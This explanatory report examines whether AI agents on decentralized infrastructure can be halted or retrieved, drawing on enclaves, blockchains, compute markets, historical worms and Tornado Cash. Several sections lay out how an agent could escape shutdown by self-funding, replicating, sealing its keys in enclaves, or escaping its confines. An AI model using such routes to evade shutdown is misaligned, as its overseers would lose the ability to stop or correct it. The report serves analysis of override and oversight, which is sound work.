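# AI agents that no one can stop or take back on decentralized infrastructure

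## What it means for an agent to be beyond recall

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions, such as sending messages, running code or making payments, with little human direction. Somebody can nearly always stop one, because most agents run on a rented cloud server and send a request to a model company at every step. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) point out in *Trustless Autonomy* that this gives two parties a kill switch: the agent's owner can end the program at any moment, and the model company can ban the account or withdraw the model.

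An agent is *unrecallable* if no one can halt or retrieve it, including the person or organization that set it running (its *launcher*). Since 2024, a number of developers have tried to build such agents. One is Costanza, which its own maker cannot turn off. Other programs have escaped their authors' control by accident, as the Morris worm did in 1988. Whether being unrecallable should also make an agent "rogue" is a separate question.

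### Halting, retrieving, and who is unable to do either

*Halting* an agent means making every running copy of it stop acting. *Retrieving* it means regaining exclusive control of it, including its keys, money, memory and copies. Someone who shuts off the only computer an agent runs on has halted it but may have retrieved nothing. If the password to the agent's funds existed only in that computer's memory, nobody can access the money anymore. Conversely, a launcher who kept a copy of the password can empty the agent's account while the agent keeps running somewhere else. Retrieval is usually harder because control has to be exclusive. Software can be copied perfectly, so a launcher who gets the agent's files back can rarely show that nobody else has them.

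An agent that its launcher cannot stop may still be stoppable by others. A launcher can give up control by throwing away a password, but if the agent runs in a commercial data center, the staff can still shut it down, and a court can order them to. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) reports that blockchain communities use the word "sovereignty" for agents that even their deployer cannot control or terminate. The deployer's inability is the easiest part of such a claim to establish, but the claim also requires that nobody else can stop the agent.

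Finally, a *unilateral override* is one party's power to stop or change an agent without anyone else's agreement, while a *collective override* is the power of several independent parties to do so by acting together. Suppose twenty companies each host a copy of an agent, so that no company can halt it alone but all twenty can together. This agent is unrecallable only in the weak sense that it has no unilateral override. To be unrecallable in the strict sense, an agent must have no collective override either.

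### What keeps an agent running

An agent needs a model, a machine to run it on, money to pay for the machine, keys that open its accounts, and a network connection. Anyone who can take one of these away and keep the agent from replacing it can stop the agent.

The model is the easiest dependence to remove. Developers such as DeepSeek and Meta have published the parameters of some of their models for download (*open weights*), and no company can ban a user from a file already on the user's own disk. But an agent that runs an open model itself, instead of relying on a model company, needs more machines and therefore more money. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 671 billion parameters, which fits on 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors.

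A *blockchain* is a public record that many independent computers keep in common, without a central bookkeeper. Allen and colleagues compare it to a bulletin board where people can post messages but nobody can remove them. The operators of the computers, called *validators*, follow a procedure to agree on which transactions enter the record and in what order. They earn fees for this, and on many blockchains they lose part of a deposit if they cheat. Each account on the record is controlled by a *private key*, a long secret number. Whoever has the key can sign a transaction that moves the money, and the validators check the signature but not who or what produced it. The system is *permissionless*, meaning anyone can use it without approval or an identity check, so a program can have an account as easily as a person can.

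A *smart contract* is a program stored on a blockchain and run by all the computers that maintain the blockchain. Once it is there, not even its creator can alter the code (Marino and Juels, *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, 2026), unless the creator built in a way to change it. This is typically an *admin key*, a secret key that lets its holder change, pause or end the contract.

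According to Marino and Juels, a government or anyone else who wants to halt transactions on a blockchain has to gain control of a majority of its nodes, which is hard for an outsider. Insiders, however, have overridden a blockchain within hours. *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More* (Buterin, 2014), a terminology guide by a founder of Ethereum, recounts how Bitcoin split in two in 2013, when one version of its software accepted a block of transactions that an older version rejected. Most of the mining pools, which do for Bitcoin roughly what validators do on other blockchains, were running the newer version, while most users were running the older one. The pool operators agreed in an online chat to abandon the branch they had been extending, and after six hours the other branch had overtaken it. The community regarded this collective override as legitimate.

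Whether an agent's funds can be frozen also depends on the kind of money it holds. Marino and Juels's claim that blockchain accounts can never be frozen applies better to a blockchain's own currency than to stablecoins, the dollar-pegged tokens that most schemes for payments between agents rely on. Allen and colleagues note that Circle and Tether, which issue the two best-known stablecoins, can freeze tokens and do so when sanctions authorities ask. Someone can also step in at exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money and at companies that keep keys for customers.

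A blockchain is a poor place to run an agent, since every validator has to repeat every computation. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Ekiden*, calculated that in August 2017 it cost $26.55 to add two numbers together a million times on Ethereum, about eight orders of magnitude more than on Amazon's cloud. The model has to run elsewhere, possibly on a *compute market*, a network in which independent owners rent out machines and a blockchain handles the matching and payments. Examples include io.net and Akash, which has reported average savings of 70 to 85 percent against Amazon. Each owner can switch off their own machine, which removes one copy of the agent but doesn't necessarily stop it, because an agent with money and a backup can rent another machine.

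### Sealed hardware and the power switch

The owner of a computer can normally read and change whatever runs on it. If an agent ran on a stranger's machine, the stranger could read its private key and take its money. A *secure enclave*, also called a trusted execution environment or TEE, is a sealed part of a processor designed to keep the machine's owner from reading or altering what is inside. The processor encrypts the enclave's data whenever it leaves the chip for ordinary memory, and it blocks the operating system from reading the enclave's contents.

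The hardware also lets people elsewhere check which program is in the enclave, through a process called *attestation*. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that only the hardware has. Anyone can compare this fingerprint with that of the published source code. If the two match, and if the chip and its manufacturer are trustworthy, the enclave is running the published program and not a version substituted by the launcher or the host.

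Running an agent in an enclave makes it harder to retrieve but does not by itself make it harder to halt. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, defines a trusted execution environment (TEE) by three properties: confidentiality of data, integrity of data and integrity of code. The definition, quoted in *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025), does not include availability. *Sanctorum* (2018), a design for enclave software, explains that the operating system cannot modify an enclave's state but can destroy the enclave without compromising its secrecy or integrity. Cheng and colleagues also note that the host can terminate an enclave at will, and that even an honest host may lose one in a power cut.

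A second copy that can take over can make an agent harder to halt. Cheng and colleagues treat enclaves as expendable. Their system stores the program's encrypted state on a blockchain and replicates the decryption keys across several enclaves, so that when one machine fails, another continues from where it stopped. Their stated aim was services that could "outlive any single node, user, or development effort". They acknowledge that each additional enclave holding the keys is one more place from which the keys could leak.

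*Dstack* (Zhou, Wang and Yin, 2025) describes a later system of this kind from Phala Network, which provides enclave hosting. In Intel's older SGX design, the key that protects an enclave's stored data is derived from the individual chip, so data sealed on one machine cannot be read on any other. If the owner retires that machine, the agent loses its memory and money. In Dstack, a separate network of key servers derives the key from the program's code and configuration, and a new machine can obtain it after authorization. In the simpler version, every key server holds the full root key, so one surviving server can restore everything. In the other version, each server holds only a share of the root key, and a set number of servers are needed.

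Under this arrangement, the host has less power to shut the agent down, but other parties gain influence. Enough of the key servers could refuse to release the key, and a smart contract determines which programs may receive it. Whoever sets up that contract decides who controls it. A developer interviewed by Hu and colleagues said his team offers three ways to govern an agent's updates and execution: a single key, several keys that must sign together, or a vote under on-chain rules. If there is a single key, whoever holds it can override the agent alone, however well sealed the hardware is.

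Enclaves also leak data. Allen and colleagues explain that current server processors are less resistant to physical attack in exchange for speed and scale, and that an attack called TEE.Fail exploits this by tapping the connection between processor and memory. A determined machine owner might therefore extract the agent's private key. That would give the owner access to the money, but it would not count as retrieving the agent if the agent still had the same key on another machine.

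### Infrastructural hardness

Hu and Rong make the fullest attempt to put these pieces into one framework. They describe an agent on decentralized infrastructure as the top of a six-layer stack. The right-hand column below lists the parties who could act at each layer.

| Layer | What it contains | Who could intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Cables, data centers, wireless links | The companies that own them, under national law |
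| Internet protocol | Rules for routing data | Network operators, though traffic can take other routes |
| Blockchain | Accounts and smart contracts | A supermajority of validators |
| Compute market | Machines for rent | Each owner, for that owner's machines |
| Secure enclave | The sealed part of the processor | The machine's owner, by cutting the power |
| Agent | Model, logic, memory, private keys | Anyone with a key to update it, if such a key exists |

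Hu and Rong use the term *infrastructural hardness* for the degree to which the underlying systems resist unilateral intervention, termination or collapse. An agent is harder to override if it runs on many machines in many places, if it alone controls its keys, if changes to the system need wide agreement, if its funds do not depend on one provider, if nobody can modify its code after deployment, and if past choices constrain later ones. The same agent on an ordinary cloud server has low hardness, however capable its model is.

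They also distinguish this property, which they call sovereignty, from autonomy. Autonomy is the degree to which an agent operates without continuous human direction, while sovereignty is the degree to which outside parties cannot unilaterally terminate it. The two vary independently. A very capable agent in a company's cloud account may work for days without instructions, yet someone can delete it with one click. A smart contract that follows a few fixed rules has almost no autonomy but may be nearly impossible to remove. Much of the evidence about stopping programs therefore comes from software without AI.

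The framework is weak on how the layers combine. Hu and Rong write that an agent inherits protection from every layer while remaining vulnerable to failures at any of them, but protection and vulnerability combine in very different ways. If an agent keeps its keys in an enclave and its money on a large blockchain but sends its questions to one commercial model that it cannot replace, the model company can halt it, and the other five layers don't help. Whether an agent can be halted therefore depends on the weakest layer for which it has no substitute. Retrieval is different, since a single strong layer, such as a well-kept private key, may be enough to prevent it.

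Their definition of sovereignty, "the practical absence of unilateral override power", also does not address groups. In their closing discussion, they say that several parties might together achieve an override that none could achieve alone, with validators and protocol governance as candidates. High hardness in their sense is therefore compatible with an effective collective override.

The IC3 survey has a similar ambiguity. Allen and colleagues define *Unstoppable Autonomous Agents* as "autonomous agents that cannot be shut down", which may also have cryptocurrency wallets, social media accounts and other tools. They see two ways for one to arise. Someone may deploy an agent intending it to persist, perhaps maliciously, or an agent built to serve users may escape its confines and replicate. The definition does not specify who cannot shut the agent down, and it does not cover retrieval.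 The survey later lists as an open research question which technical and institutional mechanisms could detect such agents and shut them down on infrastructure where no single party can intervene. If nobody could ever shut them down, that question would have no answer. The more sensible reading is that no single party can shut these agents down, and that a collective way to do so has yet to be found or built.

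### Where the idea comes from

The idea of a program that pays for its own operation is older than Bitcoin. In January 1998, the cryptographer Adam Back wrote to the Cypherpunks mailing list about how to run anonymous email relays and censorship-resistant file stores. His post, *autonomous agents* (Back, 1998), proposed a market for processor time, bandwidth and disk space in which programs would fund their own distribution. They could send profits back to their creators or use them to spread further. Back asked whether his readers would let such a bot run on their own systems, given that a well-funded one might be breaking into other people's machines. He also thought that if nobody expects hosts to vet the code they run, they would benefit from sharing the risk of running something objectionable.

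Back's market lacked a form of money that a program could own. Bitcoin supplied it, and in December 2011 the Bitcoin developer Gregory Maxwell published a more detailed sketch, *StorJ* (Maxwell, 2011). He imagined a file-hosting service that charges users in bitcoin, pays its own server bills and spends what is left on launching copies of itself at other hosting companies. The parent copy tests each child, sends it customers and takes a share of its profits. If the child stops paying or the customers complain, the parent terminates it. Once the child has proved itself, the parent hands over control "of the child to the child". After that, only the company that hosts the child can override it. Maxwell thought an instance could run this way indefinitely without a human controlling it.

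The one large gap in his program was that it could not work out how to install itself at an unfamiliar hosting company. It would have to buy the instructions from people, who would also pay for the new copy as an investment and be repaid with interest if it did well. Today's language models are an obvious candidate to fill that gap.

The Bitcoin Wiki's *Agent* entry, which traces the idea to a 2011 forum post by a user called julz and to Maxwell's elaboration of it, makes two points that still apply. When an agent's balance runs out, the server company deletes the account and the agent with it, so nobody has to decide to remove an agent that fails commercially. To keep a host from stealing the agent's earnings, a new copy could generate its private key inside protected hardware and prove this to its parent by attestation before the parent sends it any money, which is the basic design of the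 sealed agents of the 2020s.

Buterin gave the category its broadest definition in May 2014. He called an agent autonomous if it needs no specific human involvement. People may have to build the hardware it runs on, but nobody has to know that it exists. He gave the computer virus as an existing example. A more benign example was a cloud computing service that starts on one rented server and rents more as its profits grow, much as in Maxwell's sketch. He considered such agents among the hardest things to create because they run in a hostile environment, where an unscrupulous hosting company could track down every copy and replace it with one that cheats. His definition leaves open whether people can stop the agent, and a virus that needs no one's help may still be easy to remove from any particular computer.

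### Four questions for every case

Words like "unstoppable" and "sovereign" conceal these differences, and it is more informative to ask four things about any given agent.

1. **Who can stop it alone?** The candidates are the launcher, the model company, the machine's owner, the issuer of its money and anyone with an admin key. One real unilateral override is enough to show that the agent is not unrecallable.
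2. **Who can stop it by acting together?** This might be a majority of validators, all the hosts of its copies, or enough of its key servers. The parties have to be identifiable and able to coordinate, as Bitcoin's pool operators were in 2013.
3. **At what cost, and after what delay?** A server company can delete an account in seconds. Waiting for an agent to run out of money costs nothing and may take years, during which the agent goes on acting. Some overrides would also disrupt everyone else who uses the same infrastructure.
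4. **What can anyone recover?** The answer may be different for the agent's money, its keys, its memory and its copies, and after a successful halt it may still be nothing.

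## Worms that their authors could not stop

Programmers lost control of their programs long before anyone connected one to an AI model. The best-documented cases are *worms*, which copy themselves from computer to computer without help from users.

The name "worm" comes from John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), in which a character boasts of releasing a "tapeworm" that nobody can kill as long as the network exists. Real programs of the time were easier to stop. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes Creeper, which moved by itself between computers on the Arpanet, a forerunner of the Internet, in the early 1970s. A later version also copied itself, and a companion program named Reaper searched the network for copies of Creeper and logged them out.

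### A runaway experiment at Xerox

John Shoch and Jon Hupp worked at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, where more than 100 Alto computers shared a local network and mostly stood idle at night. They wanted to use the idle machines as one large computer. Their worm consisted of segments, each running on a different machine. A segment went through the network addresses in order until it found an idle machine, then sent it a request to restart and load a copy of the segment. The segments exchanged status reports. If one stopped reporting, the others treated it as failed and started a replacement.

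The experiment was benign and depended on the goodwill of the people whose machines it borrowed. The worm could not force a machine to restart. Shoch and Hupp left out the code for writing to disks so that the worm could not damage anyone's files. Their worms displayed a cartoon of the day on screens around the building, placed wake-up calls by telephone and tested the network's hardware.

One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines. By morning, dozens of Alto computers had crashed. When someone restarted one, the worm soon loaded itself onto the machine and crashed it again. Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy had been corrupted while moving between machines and could no longer start, so the worm's surviving segments never gained a working partner and kept searching for one. Nobody could tell which machines these segments were on, and some of the Altos were behind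 locked doors.

The two had built in an emergency stop because of what they call an "ill-formed but very real concern" about such an event. A particular message would make every worm segment quit, whatever else it was doing. They sent the message from a separate program, and all worm activity ceased. About 100 crashed machines remained, and someone had to walk up to each one to restart it, because a crashed Alto could not restart over the network.

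Shoch and Hupp had lost track of their worm but could still stop it on their own. They were also lucky that the fault had apparently damaged the code that starts a new copy rather than the code that listens for the stop message. If it had damaged the listening code instead, the affected copy would have kept running.

Shoch and Hupp found that a worm could also multiply without any corruption. If a broken connection separates the two segments of a worm, each segment loses contact with the other and starts a replacement. When the connection returns, there are two worms. The same could happen to any program that replaces copies it loses contact with. They made the segments exchange more information and added a "worm watcher", a separate program that monitored the network and could shrink a worm or shut it down if it grew past a limit. After that, their worms ran without trouble until someone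 deliberately stopped them, in one case after more than a month.

### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the Internet, which at the time linked about 60,000 computers. According to the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to show how poor network security was. He meant the worm to spread widely but use so little computing time that nobody would notice it.

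*With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) reports what a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found when it analyzed the program. The worm ran on only two types of computer. It got in through weak passwords, flaws in common network programs, and the lists of trusted machines that many computers kept. It did not destroy data or try to. Eichin and Rochlis call it a virus, while Spafford, in *The Internet Worm Incident*, argues that it was a worm, which is now the usual term.

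Several copies of the worm on one computer would slow the computer down and make the worm easier to notice, so Morris made each new copy check whether another was already running. If it found one, one of the two was supposed to quit. But an administrator could block the worm by making a clean computer report that it was already infected. To prevent this, the court explained, Morris had the worm keep running anyway about one time in seven. He underestimated how often copies would arrive at the same computer. The rule he added to keep other people from stopping the worm therefore helped overload the machines, which led people to discover the worm within hours.

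The ratio was only part of the problem. Eichin and Rochlis found that the check itself often failed:

- If several copies started within about 5 to 20 seconds of each other, only one of them managed to listen for newcomers. The rest kept running and could no longer be told to quit.
- On a slow computer, the exchange between two copies could time out. Infection made computers slow, so this failure fed on itself.
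- A copy that lost the check did not quit immediately. It first gathered its lists of targets and tried a round of passwords.

A computer with several copies also spread the worm faster, since each copy attacked its targets in a different random order.

#### A warning that arrived too late

Morris had nothing like the Xerox stop message, so when he learned what was happening, he could only tell other people how to protect their machines. He talked to a friend at Harvard, and at 3:34 a.m. on 3 November, Andy Sudduth posted an anonymous warning from there to a mailing list for network specialists. It listed three steps that would prevent further spread. One closed a flaw that, as far as Eichin and Rochlis knew, nobody outside Morris's circle had yet identified.

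According to its routing information, Sudduth's message reached Project Athena, MIT's campus computing project, at 5:59 on Saturday morning, some fifty hours after he sent it. One of the relay computers had been offline for most of the crisis. Many sites had shut down their mail because the worm was coming in through mail software. Eichin and Rochlis consider this a serious mistake, since the worm had other ways in and the shutdown kept administrators from learning how to fight it. The shutdown also delayed the instructions that came from the worm author's side.

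#### How other people ended it

The warning was no longer needed when it arrived. Keith Bostic of the University of California, Berkeley, had posted a first repair, which closed the hole in the mail program, at 5:58 on Thursday morning, less than two and a half hours after Sudduth wrote. Bostic also advised administrators to rename two standard programming tools that the worm needed to assemble itself on a new machine. Renaming them blocked the worm however it got in, including by routes nobody had discovered.

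Closing one hole did not stop the worm. At about six that evening, Ron Hoffmann of MIT noticed an attack from a computer that everyone had thought immune, which led his colleagues to a second flaw. Someone at Berkeley had found the same flaw around eight that morning, but his email about it went unread until the crisis was over. Bostic posted a fix for the flaw at 10:18 p.m. By Friday morning, the teams at MIT and Berkeley had reconstructed enough of the program to know that it contained no hidden destructive instructions.

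Eichin and Rochlis compare the defenses people tried. Disconnecting a site from the network worked but was inconvenient, and it cut the site off from repairs. A single command could stop the worm from spreading by creating a directory with a name the worm needed for its own files. An attempt to trigger the worm's own instruction to quit did almost nothing, because copies took so long to act on it. Killing the copies on a single machine also helped little. Staff at MIT's Statistics Center kept trying to clear their computers, but the machines kept reinfecting one another.

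Nobody was in charge of the response. The people involved phoned colleagues they knew, and on Thursday evening Gene Spafford of Purdue University set up a mailing list that brought many of them together. Bostic could publish a repair but could not install it on anyone else's computer. The group had made no plans for stopping a worm together, and took about two days to bring it under control.

People had halted the worm, but no one, including Morris, could have retrieved its code. The following week, a Purdue researcher put a partly decoded version online. The National Computer Security Center, a US government body, pressed the university until it deleted the file. Eichin and Rochlis saw little point in this, since any infected site could produce the same thing. They worried more about the reconstructed source code, because someone could add a destructive line or two, and the MIT team kept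 its own version private.

The appeals court upheld Morris's conviction on 7 March 1991. It held that prosecutors had to prove he meant to access computers without authorization, but not that he meant to cause damage, so his failure to control the worm was no defense.

#### Where the figure of 6,000 comes from

Accounts of the Morris worm usually say it infected 6,000 computers. *With Microscope and Tweezers* traces that number to a television interview on Thursday evening, in which two MIT officials mentioned that the Internet had 60,000 computers and estimated that the worm had infected 10 percent of the 2,000 at MIT. The 10 percent was "a pure guess". Some reporters applied it to the whole Internet and explained that they had done so. Others stated that the worm had hit at least 6,000 machines.

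The MIT rate could easily have been wrong for MIT, and there was no reason to expect the same rate elsewhere. According to a message from Stanford, for instance, the worm had reached most of the campus's roughly 2,500 Unix machines. Spafford writes only of "thousands of machines", and the evidence doesn't support a more exact figure.

### WannaCry and the stranger who registered a domain

WannaCry began spreading on 12 May 2017. It encrypted the files on Windows computers and demanded a ransom in bitcoin. Before encrypting anything, each copy tried to contact a long, meaningless web domain that nobody had registered, and quit if it received an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher with no connection to the authors, registered the domain the same day for about ten dollars to track the worm's spread. He found out only afterwards that he had triggered a kill switch.

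It is uncertain why the authors included the domain check. One common explanation is that it may have been meant to detect analysis, since researchers often study malicious programs in test environments that answer requests for any domain. In adding it, the authors created a unilateral override that anyone could claim by registering the domain.

The override did not restore files that the worm had already encrypted, and it did not protect computers whose network setup kept them from reaching the domain. Altered versions without a working check soon appeared. The domain also has to stay online, or copies that still check it could start spreading again. A Windows update that closed the hole the worm used was a more lasting remedy. Microsoft had released it two months before the outbreak, but many victims had not installed it.

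### PlugX, a worm without an operator

PlugX is a program for controlling other people's computers remotely and stealing their files. According to The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries*, front companies for China's Ministry of State Security developed it in 2008. In 2020 Mustang Panda, a hacking group that works for the Chinese government, modified one variant to copy itself onto USB flash drives so that it could reach computers with no network connection. This variant is a worm in a slightly looser sense than the others, since a person has to carry the drive to another computer and open it there.

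Each infected computer reported to a server at a fixed Internet address (an *IP address*) and waited for commands. By September 2023 the server at one of these addresses had stopped responding, but the worm was still spreading. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) describes how Sekoia, a French security company, obtained the address for $7, set up a server there, and was soon receiving about a thousand requests per second. SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses* reports that the original operators no longer controlled this network of infected computers.

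#### Removing it by command

The variant already had a command for deleting itself. Aimé and Meslay found that the same short reply from their server could trigger it on any infected computer. But Sekoia was wary of the legal consequences of changing strangers' computers in many countries, so it left the decision to national authorities and offered to send the command only to networks they selected.

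In the United States, this required court warrants. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, which a special agent submitted in December 2024 for the ninth and last warrant, explains the procedure. When an infected computer contacted the server, which French police could by then access, the FBI first checked that the computer was in the United States. It then sent the command, which made PlugX delete its files, remove the settings that restarted it, and stop. The FBI had tested the command and found that it did not affect legitimate files. Each warrant lasted 14 days. A federal rule allowed one judge to authorize the operation nationwide because the damaged computers were in five or more court districts.

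The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* (January 2025) reports the result in the United States, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* gives figures for the international campaign. The published numbers measure different things.

| Source | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
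| Aimé and Meslay | More than 2.5 million | IP addresses that contacted the server in six months, from over 170 countries |
| Aimé and Meslay | 90,000 to 100,000 | IP addresses that contacted it on a single day |
| FBI | At least 45,000 | US IP addresses that contacted it from September 2023 |
| U.S. Department of Justice | About 4,258 | US computers and networks from which the operation deleted PlugX |
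| Infosecurity Magazine | 5,539 | IP addresses that received removal commands in the international campaign |

These figures count Internet addresses, not infected computers. An Internet provider may give the same computer a new address every few days, which inflates a six-month total, while a whole office may share one address. The daily figure better indicates how many computers were infected, but it misses those that were offline.

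Far fewer machines were cleaned. The international total may or may not include the American machines, but even if it does not, the two add up to fewer than 10,000, about a tenth of the addresses that Sekoia had seen in a day. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 34 countries asked for data on their infected networks, 22 expressed interest in removing the worm remotely, and ten went ahead. The ten countries' campaign sent 59,475 removal commands, nearly eleven for each address, possibly because some addresses had many computers behind them or because the same computers caught the worm again.

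Reinfection was likely because the delete command left the worm on flash drives. Aimé and Meslay designed a more thorough program that also cleaned flash drives, but only those plugged in when it ran. It had to rearrange the owner's files, which they considered very intrusive, and the campaign mostly used the simple command. The worm had also spread to computers with no Internet connection, which neither command could reach. Aimé and Meslay conclude that the way the worm spreads makes it "nearly unstoppable". In its December application, after almost four months of removals, the FBI believed that numerous American computers were still infected.

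Buying the server address did not let Sekoia take back PlugX either. The worm had no reliable way to verify who was sending it commands, so anyone who intercepted its traffic or took over the address could use the infected computers. Someone less scrupulous than Sekoia could have bought the address for the same $7. Aimé and Meslay knew of three other server addresses for the worm and could not establish their status. The FBI asked the court for secrecy because it feared that the hackers would modify the malware if they heard of its operation.

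### Halting a worm by repairing its hosts

Morris could not stop his worm, and the PlugX operators could not stop theirs after they lost their server address, but other people could do a great deal against both worms. Outsiders even gained a power over PlugX that its operators had lost, and a power over WannaCry that its authors had never meant to give anyone.

They gained it because both programs responded to a signal from outside. Such a signal works quickly and doesn't require the owners of the infected computers to do anything. But it reaches only copies that are connected and working properly, and it is available only if the author included it deliberately or left it open by mistake. A more careful author could make a worm obey only commands signed with a secret key. If the author then lost the key, nobody could control the worm this way.

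Every worm relies on some weakness in the computers it enters, and a computer's owner can repair that weakness without the permission of the worm's author. Owners don't have to understand the whole program first, as Bostic's advice about renaming tools showed. Each repair also helps on its own, whereas validators who want to override a blockchain have to agree and act together. The worm spreads more slowly as vulnerable computers become scarce, and it helps if they were never the majority. Eichin and Rochlis point out that most machines on the Internet of 1988 were never in danger, because the worm ran on only two types.

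Nobody can ensure that every infected machine is repaired, because some owners never repair theirs. PlugX's victims usually did not know they had it. Whether a worm survives a restart also matters. The Morris worm ran from memory and deleted its own program file, so restarting a repaired computer removed it. PlugX runs again when the computer starts, and copies of it remain on unplugged flash drives. People almost completely stopped the Morris worm, but they have only reduced the number of PlugX infections.

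Repair also depends on the owners wanting the program gone. A worm takes computing power from people who never agreed to provide it, and most of them will fix the flaw it used once they know about it. Worms driven by AI models might find new flaws as fast as people fix the old ones, but the owners of the infected machines would still want them gone. An agent that pays for its machines does not exploit a flaw, so there is nothing to repair, and the owners earn money for as long as it runs.

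## Tornado Cash and The DAO, two tests of contracts with no off switch

A blockchain's validators are paid to host smart contracts, earning a fee whenever someone uses one, harmful or not. Two programs on Ethereum, Tornado Cash and The DAO, tested this arrangement. Neither contained any AI, so whatever made them hard to stop came from the infrastructure. Tornado Cash's main contracts kept running throughout the more than two and a half years it was under US sanctions. In 2016, a thief took a large part of The DAO's money, and Ethereum's community took it back in about a month.

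### How a contract loses its off switch

Developers who want to update a contract later have to plan for it in advance. *Smart Contracts Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink*, a commentary by the law firm Katten, describes the usual method. Users send their requests to a *proxy contract*, which forwards them to a second contract that carries them out. To upgrade the program, the developers publish a replacement for the second contract and point the proxy at it. The old code stays on the blockchain, but the proxy no longer forwards requests to it. Whoever holds the admin key can change where the proxy points.

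A contract has no off switch if its developers never built one, or if they built one and then gave up control of it. To give up control, they transfer the admin role to an address for which nobody has a private key, typically the all-zeros address. Using the role would then require a signature that no one can produce, and anyone can look up the transfer on the blockchain. Deleting the key would be less convincing, because nobody can prove that no copy exists. *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024), a US appeals court opinion about Tornado Cash, calls the transfer irreversible.

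### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a *mixer*, a program that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Normally, anyone can follow a payment on Ethereum from one account to the next. A Tornado Cash user deposits a standard amount, such as 100 ether (Ethereum's currency), into a pool of equal deposits, receives a secret password, and later uses it to withdraw the same amount to a new account. The more people use the pool, the harder it is to match withdrawals to deposits. One of the people who later sued the government had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine's war effort without Russian hackers tracing the gift to him. The Lazarus Group, which hacks for North Korea, used it to launder stolen money.

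The developers, including Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev and Roman Semenov, uploaded the first contracts in 2019 and could still update the pools. They gave up this power in 2020, after a "trusted setup ceremony" with more than 1,100 participants. Willett treats the ceremony as the act that removed their control, but it also had a cryptographic purpose. To withdraw, a user proves mathematically that they know the password for some deposit, without revealing which deposit. The proof system depends on public parameters computed from secret random numbers, and anyone who knew all of these numbers could forge proofs and empty the pools. Each participant contributed a number, so the parameters are safe if at least one participant destroyed theirs. The developers installed the new parameters and then transferred the admin role to an address that no one controls.

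As a result, at least twenty contracts, including the pools, are immutable. Other parts of Tornado Cash can be changed. For example, holders of a token called TORN can vote on optional features, though they have no power over the pools. The registry of *relayers* can also be updated. Relayers are optional middlemen who pay a user's transaction fee so that the fee does not reveal who is withdrawing.

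#### What the sanctions reached

On 8 August 2022, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs the US Treasury's sanctions, put Tornado Cash on its blacklist. The listing named the website, 37 smart contracts and a donation address, and barred Americans from dealing with any of them. Three months later, OFAC replaced it with a version that named 53 Ethereum addresses.

Companies complied quickly. The website went offline. GitHub, which hosted the source code, removed it and suspended the developers' accounts. Infura and Alchemy, which connect many wallets to Ethereum, blocked requests to the contracts, and the issuer of one stablecoin froze the coins in the pools. This made Tornado Cash inconvenient to use, and many people stopped. But copies of the website soon appeared elsewhere, and users running their own Ethereum software could reach the contracts without a website.

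The sanctions left the remaining users with less privacy, because a mixer hides each person's transactions among those of others and fewer people were using it. Otherwise, the sanctions mostly constrained people who obeyed them. Law-abiding Americans had to apply for a license to retrieve their own deposits, while, as Willett notes, the North Koreans could still withdraw theirs. He adds that people could break the law without doing anything, because anyone could send them money through Tornado Cash and they couldn't refuse it.

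The validators had more power than any of these companies, and many partly complied. Most Ethereum validators receive ready-made blocks of transactions through services called relays (unrelated to Tornado Cash's relayers). Some large relays excluded transactions involving sanctioned addresses, and in November 2022 more than 70 percent of new blocks came through relays that did this.

This slowed Tornado Cash but didn't stop it. Ethereum picks a validator at random every 12 seconds to add the next block, and a transaction needs only one willing validator. If a share *p* of blocks excludes a transaction, its average wait is about 12 / (1 − *p*) seconds. If three-quarters of blocks exclude it, it waits 48 seconds on average, and if 99 percent do, it waits 20 minutes. Allen and colleagues call this censorship resistance, meaning that a blockchain is supposed to stay available even if some of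 its validators are hostile.

Only validators could have halted Tornado Cash, by rejecting any block that contained one of its transactions, including blocks that other validators had already added. The pools would have become unusable if validators with a majority of the *stake* (the money deposited as security) had done this consistently, but they never did. Validators execute every call to a contract, so Willett is wrong to write that smart contracts "do not require validators".

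#### Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury

Six users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury. A federal court in Texas ruled against them, but the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed the ruling on 26 November 2024. The relevant statute, a 1977 law on economic emergencies, lets the president block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, so the central question was whether an immutable contract is property.

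Willett, writing for the three judges, began with the ordinary meaning of "property" as something a person can own. Ownership requires at least some control, above all the right to exclude others. Nobody can change or remove the pool contracts or keep anyone from using them, so he concluded that they are not property and that OFAC had no authority to block them.

The Treasury pointed out that its own regulations define property to include "contracts of any nature" and "services of any nature". Willett answered that everything the regulation lists is something people can own, so the definition did not help the Treasury. He also concluded that immutable smart contracts are neither legal contracts nor services. A legal contract needs at least two parties, and nobody is on the other side of an immutable smart contract to make or accept an offer. A service involves human effort, whereas the pool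 contracts are tools that do nothing until a user sends them a deposit or a password.

The lower court had compared the contracts to a vending machine, which is a standing offer to anyone who puts in a coin. Willett replied that a vending machine has an owner who can restock it, unplug it or destroy it. Tornado Cash's developers could do none of these things to the pools, even if they wanted to keep North Korea out.

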